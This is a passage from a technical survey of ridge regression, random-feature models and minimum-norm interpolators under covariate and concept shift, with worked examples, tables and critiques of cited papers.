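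If p < n, negative penalties never help under covariate shift. Least squares is already unbiased there, so a negative λ would add bias and raise the variance as well. When p > n, the unpenalised fit already shrinks the signal, sometimes by more than is good for the test distribution, and a negative λ takes some of that shrinkage back. For Σ = I, Patil and colleagues prove that the best penalty is negative if

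βᵀΣ₀β > t(|β|² + (φ/(φ − 1))³σ²).

The test inputs must vary more along the signal than they do on average, by a margin that grows with the noise. With φ = 2, |β|² = 1, t = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a test variance above 1.8 along β is enough. The table gives the excess risk from the exact formula when that variance is 4.

| penalty λ | effective regularisation μ | excess risk without shift | excess risk with shift |
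|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| −0.1 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| −0.15 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.42 |

In-distribution validation would pick λ = 0.2, which is the worst of the four under the shift. At λ = −0.1 the average fit recovers about 56% of β instead of 50%, which outweighs the extra variance. The variance increases sharply as λ gets closer to the limit of about −0.17. The gain here from using a negative penalty instead of none is about 6%, which is smaller than the loss from tuning on the wrong distribution.

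The best penalty can also be negative without distribution shift, if the training inputs vary more in some directions than in others and the signal lies mostly in the high-variance directions. Kobak and colleagues reported a negative optimal penalty on real data in 2020, and Patil and colleagues give a general condition for when this happens. Under concept shift, the best penalty can be negative even when p < n, for example if the true coefficients double between training and test.

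Patil and colleagues also looked for the effect in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They turned each image into 1,000 random nonlinear features and trained ridge regression to predict the digit's value from 64 images, averaging the results over 100 such training sets. They created a shift by removing more and more digits from the test set.

| digits removed from the test set | best penalty |
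|---|---|
| none | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3, 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.44 |

The best penalty falls steadily until the ones are removed too, and then jumps to its highest value, 1.44. Patil and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the best penalty becomes positive again in this case, although their table's caption describes a gradual move towards more negative penalties. They suggest that removing the ones reduces the alignment between signal and test inputs.

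The experiment confirms that a shift can push the best penalty below zero on real images, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Removing digits changes both the covariance of the features and the best linear relation between features and digit value, so covariate and concept shift are mixed in unknown proportions. The explanation for the ones also came after the result, and nobody computed the alignment condition beforehand to predict where the sign would change.

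### Choosing the penalty without test labels

These best penalties minimise the error on the test distribution, which a practitioner usually can't measure. Without a shift, cross-validation can be used to choose the penalty. Patil, Wei and colleagues prove in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* that it tracks the out-of-sample error uniformly over a range of penalties, including zero and some negative values. If the signal has no preferred direction, the earlier result for such signals implies that the same penalty also suits any covariate shift. For other signals, Patil and colleagues leave open how to choose the penalty. They mention a 2023 method by Wang that tunes ridge on pseudo-labels, the predictions of a lightly penalised first fit, but its guarantees cover the low-dimensional case and may not extend to p comparable to n.

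*Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (2026), a paper on causal inference, estimates the prediction risk for a treated group at every penalty in a range. Under the paper's conditions, the estimate becomes uniformly accurate across the range in large samples, so the penalty that minimises it has nearly the lowest risk for that group.

Self-distillation can correct a badly chosen penalty after training. It retrains a model on a mixture of the true labels and the model's own predictions. Hien, Patil and Rinaldo prove in *Optimal Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* that the best mixture strictly lowers the error, including under distribution shift, at every penalty λ where a small change in λ would change the error.

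If self-distillation retrains the model on labels that give weight ξ to its own predictions and 1 − ξ to the original labels, the new coefficients equal β̂ + ξλ · ∂β̂/∂λ. A positive ξ therefore moves the coefficients in the same direction as a small increase in the penalty. If that direction raises the error, a negative ξ moves them the other way, which is why the theorem allows mixing weights outside the range from 0 to 1. The best ξ under a shift still depends on the test distribution, so choosing it requires some knowledge of that distribution.

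### More data never hurts a well-tuned fit

With a fixed penalty, extra data can make ridge regression worse. In the earlier double-descent table, nearly doubling the data (from φ = 2 to φ = 1.1) raises the excess risk of the unpenalised fit from 3.5 to 10.45. With the best penalty at each φ, the excess risk in the same setting falls from 3.11 to 1.98, then to 1.59 at φ = 0.9 and 0.74 at φ = 0.5.

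Patil and colleagues prove this in general. For a fixed signal and noise level, the lowest error over all allowed penalties never rises as φ falls, whatever the covariate or concept shift.

The exact formula shows that, when λ is chosen optimally and the number of inputs is fixed, more data cannot increase the error. As the sample grows, raising λ can hold μ at its old value. The sample size then affects the error only through ṽ, which falls because its numerator shrinks and its denominator grows. Every term that contains ṽ is positive or zero, so the total error cannot rise, and choosing a better μ can only lower it further. The argument also holds if only positive penalties are allowed.

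On MNIST, the tuned error fell for all five versions of the test set as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images. This is a weak test of the theorem, because with 1,000 features the model stayed far from p = n, where the unpenalised error peaks. The theorem also assumes that λ is tuned to the shifted error, so its guarantee doesn't cover a λ tuned on the training distribution unless the same λ is best for both.

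The original proof uses the fact that averaging many fits, each trained on a random part of the data, has the same effect as fitting all the data with a larger ridge penalty. When p < n and there is only covariate shift, averaging unpenalised fits on subsamples of the right size does as well as the best ridge fit. When p > n it may not, because the best penalty may be negative and subsampling can only add regularisation.

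### Pooling or ensembling several training sources

Training data often come from several sources, such as hospitals with different patients. One can pool the data and fit a single model, or fit one model per source and average their predictions (ensembling). *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) compares the two when the sources have different input means but share coefficients and noise variance. The test inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variances.

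If the signal has no preferred direction and every fit uses its own best penalty, a single fit to the pooled data has a lower excess risk than the best-weighted ensemble of fits to the separate sources. Ramchandran and Mukherjee give an exact ratio of the two excess risks for two sources with Σ = I. In the running example, |β|² = 1, σ² = 0.5 and φ = 2 for the pooled data, so two sources of equal size have φ = 4 each. The pooled fit has an excess risk of 0.71, and the ensemble has 0.78, about 10% more.

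Pooling should keep its advantage over ensembling for any number of sources and any differences between their covariances, provided the sources share the same coefficients and noise level. An ensemble of ridge fits is linear in the labels, and when the signal has no preferred direction, pooled ridge with the right λ has the lowest average risk of any method linear in the labels, whatever the training inputs.

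Without penalties, whether pooling or the ensemble has lower excess risk depends on the noise level and on φ, the ratio p/n for the pooled data. For two equal sources and p < n/2, the ensemble's excess risk is (1 − φ)/(1 − 2φ) times that of the pooled fit, or 1.5 times at φ = 0.25. Near φ = 1, the ensemble does much better because the pooled fit is at its double-descent peak, while each member of the ensemble, fit to half the data, is already past its own. For φ > 1, pooling has lower excess risk only if the noise is low. At φ = 2, σ²/|β|² must be below about 0.19.

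In the running example this ratio is 0.5, so the unpenalised ensemble has a lower excess risk than the pooled fit, 0.74 compared with 1.0. Ramchandran and Mukherjee therefore overgeneralise their result when they say in their introduction that pooling is better whenever both methods are overparameterised. The unpenalised ensemble also has a lower excess risk than the ensemble of individually tuned fits, whose excess risk is 0.78. Averaging already cancels some of each member's error, so the penalty that is best for one model alone is too strong for a member of an ensemble.

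Simulations agree with the theory for tuned ridge. They used 2,000 samples, split equally between two sources, and between 250 and 6,000 inputs, with each penalty chosen by cross-validation. The ensemble's error was always between 1.06 and 1.62 times the pooled model's. Changing the distance or angle between the two sources' means made almost no difference, and splitting the data randomly in half gave the same results as splitting it by source. The ensemble has higher error because each of its members is trained on half the data.

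The two splits are similar partly because of the set-up. Two sources with different means differ in only a few directions out of hundreds or thousands, which hardly affects a signal spread evenly over all of them. For a fixed signal, Ramchandran and Mukherjee derive formulas for both errors but do not establish which is lower in general, because that depends on how the signal lines up with the sources' means, which is hard to estimate when p is comparable to n.

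## What adding parameters does to robustness in random-feature models

Practitioners often report that larger networks are more robust to distribution shift. Plain linear regression is unsuitable for testing this claim because adding a parameter means adding an input, which changes the task. A random-feature model has a random, fixed first layer and can gain parameters while the inputs stay the same.

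### Random features and the ranking of shifts

To build the model, draw N weight vectors w₁, …, w_N with independent standard normal entries, and keep them fixed. Then turn each input x into N features,

z_k = g(w_kᵀx/√p),

where the activation g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For x = (1, 2), the weight vector (1, 1) gives the feature 3/√2, or about 2.1, and (1, −1) gives zero. Finally, fit the labels by ridge regression on the features instead of the original inputs. Training changes only the N output weights, so N measures the size of the model and p describes the data.

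Tripuraneni and colleagues compute the excess risk of this model under covariate shift. The inputs are Gaussian, with covariance Σ in training and Σ₀ at test. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the function's coefficients are random with no preferred direction. The number of samples n, the input dimension p and the number of features N go to infinity at fixed ratios.

In this limit the model can learn only linear functions of the input, however many features it has. One of the main attractions of size in real networks is that it lets them represent more complicated relations, so any benefit of size in this theory must have another cause.

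The effect of a shift depends on how much the test inputs vary along each training direction. Let v_j be the training eigenvector with training variance s_j. Its overlap coefficient is

t_j = v_jᵀΣ₀v_j,

which is the variance of the test inputs along v_j. If the two covariances share eigenvectors, this is the same t_j as in the earlier formulas, but the definition also works when they don't.

The overlap coefficients give a way to rank shifts. Test distribution A is easier than test distribution B if the ratio of A's overlap coefficient to B's never falls as the training variance s_j rises, and A's average test variance is no larger than B's. A shift is hard if it is harder than no shift, which means that t_j/s_j never rises with s_j. Such a shift moves test variance from the strong directions, which the model learns well, to the weak ones.

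Suppose a third of the directions have training variance 2 and the rest have 0.5, so the average is 1. A test distribution with variance 1/3 along the strong directions and 4/3 along the weak ones has the same average. The ratio of test to training variance is 1/6 for the strong directions and 8/3 for the weak ones, so this shift is hard. If the test variance is instead 8/3 along the strong directions and 1/6 along the weak ones, the ratios are 4/3 and 1/3, and the shift is easy.

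Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, of two shifts with the same average variance as the training data, the harder one gives at least as high a bias. It also gives at least as high a total error if the label noise σ² is at most ω, a constant that measures how nonlinear the activation is. In the high-dimensional limit, each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise. For inputs with average variance 1, ω is the ratio of that noise's variance to the variance of the linear part, about 0.36 for ReLU. If σ² exceeds ω and the penalty is too small, an easier shift can give a higher error than a harder one.

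This ranking is only a partial order, because many pairs of shifts are not comparable. For example, suppose four groups of directions have training variances 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. One shift changes these to 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24, and another to 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6. Neither shift is harder by the definition, and which one gives the higher error depends on the network's width and activation function.

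### Why more features reduce the error

The interpolation threshold is N = n, where the model has just enough features to fit the training data exactly. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington prove that, past this threshold and without a ridge penalty, the bias, variance and total error under a covariate shift never increase as features are added, and neither does the difference in error between a harder and an easier shift. They first proved this in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* for shifts that keep the average input variance the same. Their longer paper extends the result to some shifts that change it.

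The result for the bias also holds below the threshold and with any fixed, non-negative penalty. The proof for the variance requires a penalty of zero, although the numerical results suggest that a small penalty makes no difference.

Bias and variance have a slightly different meaning here than in the previous sections, because the averages are over the training inputs and the random first layer as well as the label noise. If two networks' predictions differ only because their first layers differ, that difference counts as variance.

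The exact formula shows where the improvement comes from. Let k_j be the share of the true coefficient along direction j that the average fit retains. With N > n, no penalty and equal average variances, the formula for the excess risk rearranges to

excess risk = C + A · n/(N − n),

A = (σ² + avg[s_j(1 − k_j)]) · (ω + avg[t_j(1 − k_j)]) / (ω + avg[s_j(1 − k_j)]),

where avg is the average over directions. Neither the shares k_j nor the constants C and A depend on N. The bias, avg[t_j(1 − k_j)²], is part of C, so it stays level past the threshold, and the whole improvement is a fall in variance.

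This variance comes from the random first layer. The model's predictions depend on the features only through the product of each feature's values at pairs of inputs, averaged over the N features. With few features, these averages vary widely between random first layers. Fitting the labels exactly when N is barely above n also requires large output weights, which amplify the differences. As N grows, the averages converge, and networks with different first layers make nearly the same predictions.

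A hard shift increases this variance as well as the bias. It puts more test variance in directions where the fit retains little of the coefficient, which raises avg[t_j(1 − k_j)] and therefore A. Adding features removes the error that this variance contributes, including the part due to the shift, which narrows the gap between shifted and unshifted error.

The table shows the formula's results for the example with training variances of 2 and 0.5, using ReLU features, twice as many samples as inputs, σ² = 0.1 and no penalty. Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 1.

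| features per sample, N/n | easy shift | no shift | hard shift | hard minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| infinite | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The wider model here is more robust as measured by the gap in the last column, which shrinks from 0.23 to 0.09, but less robust as measured by the ratio of shifted to unshifted error, which rises from 1.3 to 1.8. Tripuraneni and colleagues define robustness by the gap.

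The theorem also compares random-feature models only with each other. In this example, plain least squares on the original inputs has an excess risk of 0.10 without a shift and 0.18 under the hard shift, slightly better than an infinitely wide network. The network does worse because the true relation is linear, so the nonlinear part of its features is noise. At infinite width, that noise acts like a ridge penalty with λ = φω, which is about 0.18 here, well above the best value of 0.05.

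### When more features raise the error

The bias can increase with N if the shift changes the overall scale of the inputs. A nonlinear activation has a different average slope for small inputs than for large ones. Let ξ be the average slope on test inputs divided by the average slope on training inputs. At test time, the model behaves as if it retained a share ξk_j of each coefficient instead of k_j, so the bias becomes avg[t_j(1 − ξk_j)²].

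If ξ is at most 1, a larger share k_j always lowers the bias. If ξ is above 1, a large share can make the predictions overshoot. Tripuraneni and colleagues show this with the activation g(u) = u·exp(−u²) and an average input variance of 1 in training and 0.25 at test. Here ξ is about 2.8, so the best share to retain is about 0.35. With a fixed positive penalty, adding features keeps increasing the shares even past the interpolation threshold. Once the shares exceed about 0.35, the bias rises and, in this example, raises the total error too. Retuning the penalty on the test distribution removes the problem.

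This exception probably matters less for many modern networks. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that standardised inputs and normalisation layers keep the scale roughly constant. ReLU also has an average slope of one half for centred Gaussian inputs of any scale, so ξ is always 1. The risk is greater when the activation flattens out for large inputs and the test inputs are smaller than the training inputs.

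More features can also hurt when the penalty is tuned on the training distribution. In a numerical example with σ² = 1 and a hard enough shift, the test error still peaked as N grew, although not at N = n. Tuning the penalty on the test distribution removed the peak. The two penalties become the same at infinite width, which extends the earlier result for ridge regression on signals with no preferred direction.

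The result doesn't carry over to concept shift. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, studies random-feature forecasts of stock returns. Returns are very noisy, and their relation to economic indicators changes over time. He measures the model's error relative to always predicting zero. If the signal-to-noise ratio is lower at test than in training, the shift distorts this relative error more as the number of features grows. This is compatible with the benefits under covariate shift, because the relation he studies changes between training and test, though Laguerre describes the two results as at odds.

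### Interpolators that fail only after the shift

In the table, even an infinitely wide model has some excess risk when there is no shift. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the in-distribution excess risk goes to zero but the out-of-distribution excess risk does not. The model is the minimum-norm interpolator on ReLU random features. The test inputs are x + δ, where the shift δ is random, independent of x, and can vary about as much as x does. The function relating inputs to labels may be nonlinear, but it is the same in training and testing.

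Their data have at least n⁴ input dimensions for n samples, so even ten samples require 10,000 dimensions. Most of these dimensions must be weak directions, and the interpolator stores the label noise of each training sample mainly there. A new input from the training distribution is nearly orthogonal to the stored noise, so the noise hardly affects its prediction. The shift δ makes the predictions more sensitive to this noise.

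Hao and colleagues prove that the out-of-distribution excess risk is at least a constant times

σ²τ(p/N + q),

where τ is the strength of the shift and q is the share of the total input variance that lies in weak directions. Increasing N reduces p/N but has no effect on q. In one of their examples, the j-th eigenvalue is j^(−5/6) and p = n⁵, and q tends to 1. The lower bound then falls by at most half as N grows from p to infinity. Their upper bound also has terms that don't shrink with N, so width removes only part of the damage.

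Ensembling has a similar effect, because averaging K models with different random first layers cancels some of the variance those layers introduce. The guaranteed proportional improvement grows with K as 1 − 1/K, but it also depends on p/N. When N is much larger than p, the first layer contributes almost no variance and the ensemble is no better than a single model.

Both effects appeared in simulations. The out-of-distribution loss fell with more features and with ensembling, and ensembling helped less as N grew. But the simulations used 40 samples and 40 inputs, far from the theorem's regime. The label noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005, so the theorem's noise term probably explains little of the loss. Bias, or variance that doesn't come from label noise, seems a more likely cause.

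Hao and colleagues used DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, clip art and other kinds of image, to check that real shifts are as large as their theory allows. They passed the images through a pretrained network and found that several of the large eigenvalues of the feature covariances differed considerably between photographs and the other kinds. This supports the assumption about the size of the shift but doesn't test the effect of width.

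### Model size and robustness in trained networks

If the theory applies to real networks, wider networks trained on the same data should have lower error after a covariate shift, and a smaller gap between their error on shifted and unshifted data. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hendrycks and colleagues, which found that larger image models deteriorate less under distribution shift and suggested that increasing model size could improve robustness.

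More recent evidence on image classifiers is mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures accuracy as an image gradually changes, for example from a photograph into a painting. Larger models were more robust, but partly because they were more accurate to begin with. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), larger versions of ordinary classifiers did no better on Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection on tissue images from a new hospital. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, a 101-layer network did better than a 50-layer one, but still larger networks did not improve further.

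Size can even go with worse results when networks start from random weights. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives these average scores under shift for residual networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers:

| data and training | 18 layers | 50 layers | 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| controlled data, from scratch | 62.4 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| controlled data, pretrained | 81.5 | 82.6 | 80.0 |
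| real-world data, from scratch | 53.9 | 52.6 | 47.0 |
| real-world data, pretrained | 61.6 | 67.8 | 67.5 |

Pretraining made a much bigger difference than size, and it reversed the larger networks' disadvantage on real-world data. These results don't refute the theorem, because the networks differ mainly in depth, while N is a width. Some of the controlled shifts also involve features that predict the label only in training, and in that case larger models can do worse in theory. But the results show that adding layers is not a reliable way to make an image classifier robust.

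In the random-feature theory, size helps under shift only by raising in-distribution accuracy. Without a penalty, the shifted error past the threshold is an exact linear function of the unshifted error as N varies. If a larger network had the same in-distribution accuracy as a smaller one but a smaller loss under shift, the theory would not explain the difference.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports such a case. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and the experimenters split the same text into unusual pieces. This is close to a pure covariate shift because the question and its correct answer stay the same. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored 44 to 45 with ordinary splitting, but the loss from random splitting fell from 21%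 for the smallest to 16% for the largest. This suggests that size can help robustness separately from accuracy, although the models may also differ in their training.

The benefit of adding parameters tends to level off. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added distracting material to the prompts of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, with the clearest gain between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The results for 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical.

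*FLUKE* (2025) compares three Llama 3.1 models on mathematics questions with 11 kinds of change to the wording. The average unrobustness score, where lower is better, fell from 10.4% with 8 billion parameters to 3.8% with 70 billion, then rose to 5.4% with 405 billion. *FLUKE* describes this as a diminishing benefit, but the largest model did worse than the middle one on seven of the 11 changes. Negation remained difficult at every size, with scores of 22%, 17% and 18%.

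The random-feature formula also has diminishing returns, because n/(N − n) becomes negligible once N is much larger than n. The resemblance may be a coincidence. Large language models usually train on far more tokens than they have parameters, so they are probably not past an interpolation threshold. Their features also change during training.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) analyses simplified transformers that learn a task from examples in the prompt, which are closer to language models than random-feature models are. The largest shift such a transformer can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so tolerating twice the shift takes four times the capacity. These shifts are adversarial changes of task, not covariate shifts. Experiments on 21 pretrained models from five families matched the predicted trends only qualitatively, and very deep models again showed diminishing returns.

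## Fitting noisy labels exactly, then testing on shifted inputs

The interpolators that Hao and colleagues studied show benign overfitting. They fit every noisy training label exactly, yet their excess risk on fresh data from the training distribution goes to zero as the sample grows. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett et al., 2020) shows when the minimum-norm interpolator behaves this way. The data must have a few high-variance directions, which carry the signal, and very many low-variance ones, which absorb the noise. A covariate shift can change the test variance in either group, and the same shift can raise the error of one interpolator and lower that of another.

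### How weak directions absorb label noise

Suppose the inputs have 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions with variance 0.001, and there are 100 training samples. The weak part of a training input has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The inner product between the weak parts of two different inputs is only about 0.1 in size, because its 10,000 terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The interpolator can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that input's weak part to the coefficients, which hardly changes its prediction for any other input.

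The same is true of new inputs from the training distribution. If a training label contains noise ε, the multiple is about ε/10, which changes a new prediction by about 0.1 × ε/10 = ε/100. The changes from all 100 training labels have random signs, so their sum has a variance of about 100 × (σ/100)² = 0.01σ².

The general result uses the effective rank of the weak directions,

R = (Σ_{j>k} s_j)² / Σ_{j>k} s_j²,

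where k is the number of strong directions and s_j is the training variance along direction j, in decreasing order. R equals the number of weak directions if they all have the same variance, and is smaller if a few of them dominate. The noise adds a variance of about σ²n/R to new predictions, which is the 0.01σ² of the example, where R = 10,000. If a single weak direction held half of the total weak variance, R would be at most 4, however many other weak directions there were.

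The k strong directions add a variance of about σ²k/n, as in least squares with k inputs. Overfitting is benign only if k/n and n/R both go to zero as n grows. The total input variance must also become small compared with n times the largest variance, or the interpolator shrinks the signal too much.

### When the same shift helps or hurts

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) extends this analysis to shifted test inputs. The minimum-norm interpolator is β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. As calculated above, the weak directions add roughly W times the identity matrix to XXᵀ, where W is their total training variance, so the interpolator behaves like ridge regression with a penalty of λ = W/n.

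The variance of a ridge coefficient, σ²s_j/(n(s_j + λ)²), is about σ²/(ns_j) in a strong direction, where s_j is much larger than λ, and about σ²ns_j/W² in a weak one. Multiplying by the test variances t_j and adding up gives

variance ≈ σ² [ (1/n) Σ_{j≤k} t_j/s_j + (n/W²) Σ_{j>k} t_j s_j ].

Without a shift, this is σ²(k/n + n/R). If the shift multiplies the variance by a in every strong direction and by b in every weak one, it becomes

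variance ≈ σ²(a·k/n + b·n/R).

If the multipliers differ within a group, a is their average over the strong directions, and b is their s_j²-weighted average over the weak directions. Mallinar and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form, assuming that the two covariances share eigenvectors and that the inputs are combinations of independent variables with light tails.

A shift that raises both variances always hurts, and one that lowers both always helps. When a and b lie on opposite sides of 1, whether the shift hurts or helps depends on n/R. The table gives the variance in units of σ² for k/n = 0.1.

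| shift | n/R = 0.5 | n/R = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| a = 2, b = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| a = 0.1, b = 2 | 1.01 | 0.03 |

At n/R = 0.5, most of the variance comes from noise in the weak directions, so reducing the test variance there outweighs doubling it in the strong ones. At n/R = 0.01, the weak directions add almost nothing, so only the doubling matters. Mallinar and colleagues call these regimes mild and severe overparameterisation, and the two kinds of shift beneficial and malignant. The effect of a shift changes sign at n/R = (k/n)(a − 1)/(1 − b), which is 0.11 for the shift with a = 2 and 0.09 for the shift with a = 0.1.

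The proof of this classification compares the upper and lower bounds instead of the variances. These bounds differ by a constant factor, so the proof establishes the direction of a change only when the change is larger than that factor. The exact ridge formula of Patil and colleagues determines the direction for the shift with a = 2 and b = 0.1. For 100 samples, 10 strong directions and equal, very small feature variances in the weak directions, it shows the model's variance falling from 1.02 to 0.49 at n/R = 0.5 and rising from 0.12 to 0.23 at n/R = 0.01. The change switches sign at n/R of about 0.14, instead of the 0.11 obtained from the bounds.

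In one simulation, Mallinar and colleagues varied the number of inputs p with n = 60, k = 10, a = 2 and b = 0.1, and the effect of the shift changed sign twice. With 10 inputs, all strong, the classical trace formula predicts that the shift doubles the excess risk. The same formula predicts that, as weak inputs are added, the shift starts to help at around p = 21. The shift hurts again once p reaches a few hundred, when there are enough weak directions to make their noise negligible.

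The total variance of the test inputs can be a misleading guide to the error. Another simulation had 500 samples and 4,900 inputs, 70 of them with variance 1 and the rest with variance 0.005. Setting a = 1.125 and b = 0.65 raises the total input variance slightly, from 94.2 to 94.4, but the rule predicts that the variance term will fall from 0.24σ² to 0.22σ². With a = 0.875 and b = 1.35, the total falls to 93.9 and the predicted variance term rises to 0.26σ². The simulated excess risk moved in the predicted direction in both cases.

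Mallinar and colleagues focus on variance because they found the bias negligible, reporting a value below 10⁻¹⁶ in this simulation. That figure cannot be right, because the true coefficients had a total length of 1 and were spread over all 4,900 inputs, and 500 samples cannot recover most of them. The exact formula gives a bias of about 0.005, which is still negligible compared with the variance at the noise levels they used, but would not be if the signal were stronger in the weak directions.

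Having more weak directions also lets the interpolator handle larger shifts in those directions. The variance still goes to zero if b grows with the sample size, as long as b grows more slowly than R/n. The extra weak directions don't help with shifts in the strong directions, where a has to grow more slowly than n/k regardless of R.

### Test inputs with any covariance

Tang and colleagues bound the error for any test covariance, even one whose eigenvectors differ from those of the training covariance. They keep the same assumptions about strong and weak directions in training. In their variance bound, the weak directions contribute n·tr(Σ_w Σ₀_w)/W², where Σ_w and Σ₀_w are the training and test covariances restricted to the weak directions.

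If the weak training variances are all equal, the stored noise has the same expected size in every weak direction, so this trace depends only on the total test variance in those directions. In the example with 10,000 weak directions, that total is 10, and the variance term would stay at 0.01σ² even if all of that test variance were in a single weak direction. So only the training inputs need a high effective rank in the weak directions.

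The bias is more sensitive to the pattern. Its bound depends on the largest test variance along any weak direction, which rises 10,000-fold when all the variance moves into one such direction. With 100 samples, this raises the bound about a hundredfold. The interpolator recovers almost none of a true coefficient in a weak direction, so the actual bias can also rise steeply if the signal has a component in the direction that gained the variance.

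If the shift is bounded and the signal lies almost entirely in the strong directions, the excess risk can fall as 1/n, the same rate as without a shift. Tang and colleagues simulated this with 10 strong directions and n² weak ones, using random test covariances that made either group up to 100 times harder. The excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator fell with a slope near −1 on logarithmic axes in every case. Larger shifts raised the error but did not make it fall more slowly.

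### Principal component regression

A large shift towards the weak directions can make ridge regression's error fall more slowly as the number of training samples, n, grows. Tang and colleagues construct an example where the training inputs have variance 1 in a fixed number of strong directions and variance about 1/√n in about √n weak ones. All the signal is in the strong directions, and the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction.

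The ridge formula shows why no choice of penalty works well here. With little or no penalty, each weak coefficient has a variance of about σ²/√n, and the √n of them together add a constant σ² to the test error. A larger penalty λ cuts this total to about σ²/(nλ²), but it also shrinks the strong coefficients, which adds a squared bias of about λ²|β|². The sum reaches its minimum of about 2σ|β|/√n when λ is proportional to n^(−1/4). Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 1/√n for every positive penalty.

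Principal component regression does better. It projects the inputs onto the k leading eigenvectors of the sample covariance and fits least squares to the result. The coefficients in the other directions are then close to zero, so test variance in those directions adds little error. To simplify the proof, Tang and colleagues use half of the data to find the eigenvectors and the other half for the regression. The excess risk has a variance part of order 1/n, as in least squares with k inputs, and a bias part from errors in the estimated eigenvectors. In this example the bias part is also of order 1/n.

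With 10,000 samples, 10 strong directions, σ² = 0.1 and |β| = 1, ridge regression with its best penalty has an excess risk of about 0.005, compared with about 0.0004 for principal component regression. In simulations of this kind, the excess risk fell as n^(−0.48) for ridge with the best of the penalties tried and as n^(−0.99) for principal component regression.

The example has only about k + √n inputs that vary, fewer than n for large samples, although Tang and colleagues present this result as part of a theory of overparameterised models. The slow rate comes from using one penalty for directions that need different amounts of shrinkage.

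The method also does poorly when the signal lies in a direction it drops. On the taxi company's airport route, with a true waiting-time coefficient of 3, principal component regression with k = 1 would drop waiting time and have an excess risk of about 9, compared with 1.0 for least squares. The user has to choose k, and the estimated eigenvectors are accurate only if there is a clear gap between the training variances of the strong and weak directions.

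### Using a few labelled samples from the test distribution

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, propose a two-step interpolator for users who have a large training set and a small labelled sample from the test distribution. The first step computes the minimum-norm interpolator of the training set. The second finds the coefficient vector closest to the first step's among all those that fit the small sample exactly. Gradient descent on the small sample reaches the same solution if it starts from the first step's coefficients.

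The earlier example had one sample, x = (1, 2) with y = 5, and true weights (3, 1). The minimum-norm fit predicts 0 on the input (2, −1), where the correct value is 5. If earlier training gave the weights (2.8, 0.9), the exact fit closest to them is (2.88, 1.06), which predicts 4.7 on the same input. The new sample determines the weights only along its own direction, and the perpendicular part comes from the earlier training.

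The second step keeps some noise from the earlier training, so transfer always adds variance and helps only if it removes more bias. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of equal variance, Kim and colleagues derive exactly when it does. Let β₀ be the true coefficients at test, δ the difference between the training and test coefficients, and n₁ the number of training samples, all with noise variance σ². The two-step fit has a lower expected excess risk than the minimum-norm fit to the new sample alone if

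(|β₀|² − |δ|²)/σ² > p/(p − n₁ − 1).

With p = 1,000, |β₀|² = 10, |δ|² = 4 and σ² = 1, transfer helps for training sets of up to 832 samples and works best with 591. Beyond 591 samples, more training data make the result worse, because the first fit approaches its double-descent peak at n₁ = p. With 50 samples from the test distribution, the best transfer lowers the excess risk from 9.55 to 7.56. This is still a poor fit, since always predicting zero would give 10. Uncorrelated inputs have no strong directions that could help the interpolator.

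Kim and colleagues also describe a "free-lunch" covariate shift, in which the training covariance is α times the test covariance, with α > 1. The bias stays the same and the added variance falls by a factor of α. Larger training inputs make the same label noise matter less, so the effect is like having cleaner training data.

The simulations used 25 samples from the test distribution and three training sets of 75 samples each. When both the coefficients and the covariances differed, transfer from one of the three sets was worse than no transfer. Cross-validation on the 25 test samples identified this set, and a weighted average of the other two fits had lower error than any competing method. A single interpolator fitted to all the data did very badly under these shifts. This differs from the earlier result in favour of pooling, which assumed the same coefficients everywhere and a well-chosen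 ridge penalty.

### Blurred and noisy images

Mallinar and colleagues tested their rule on photographs of dogs and trucks from CIFAR-10. They treated each image as a vector of 3,072 pixel values and fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to labels of 0 and 1, using 500, 1,000 or 2,000 training images. In some runs they flipped up to half the training labels. The test images came from CIFAR-10C, which adds corruptions at five levels of severity.

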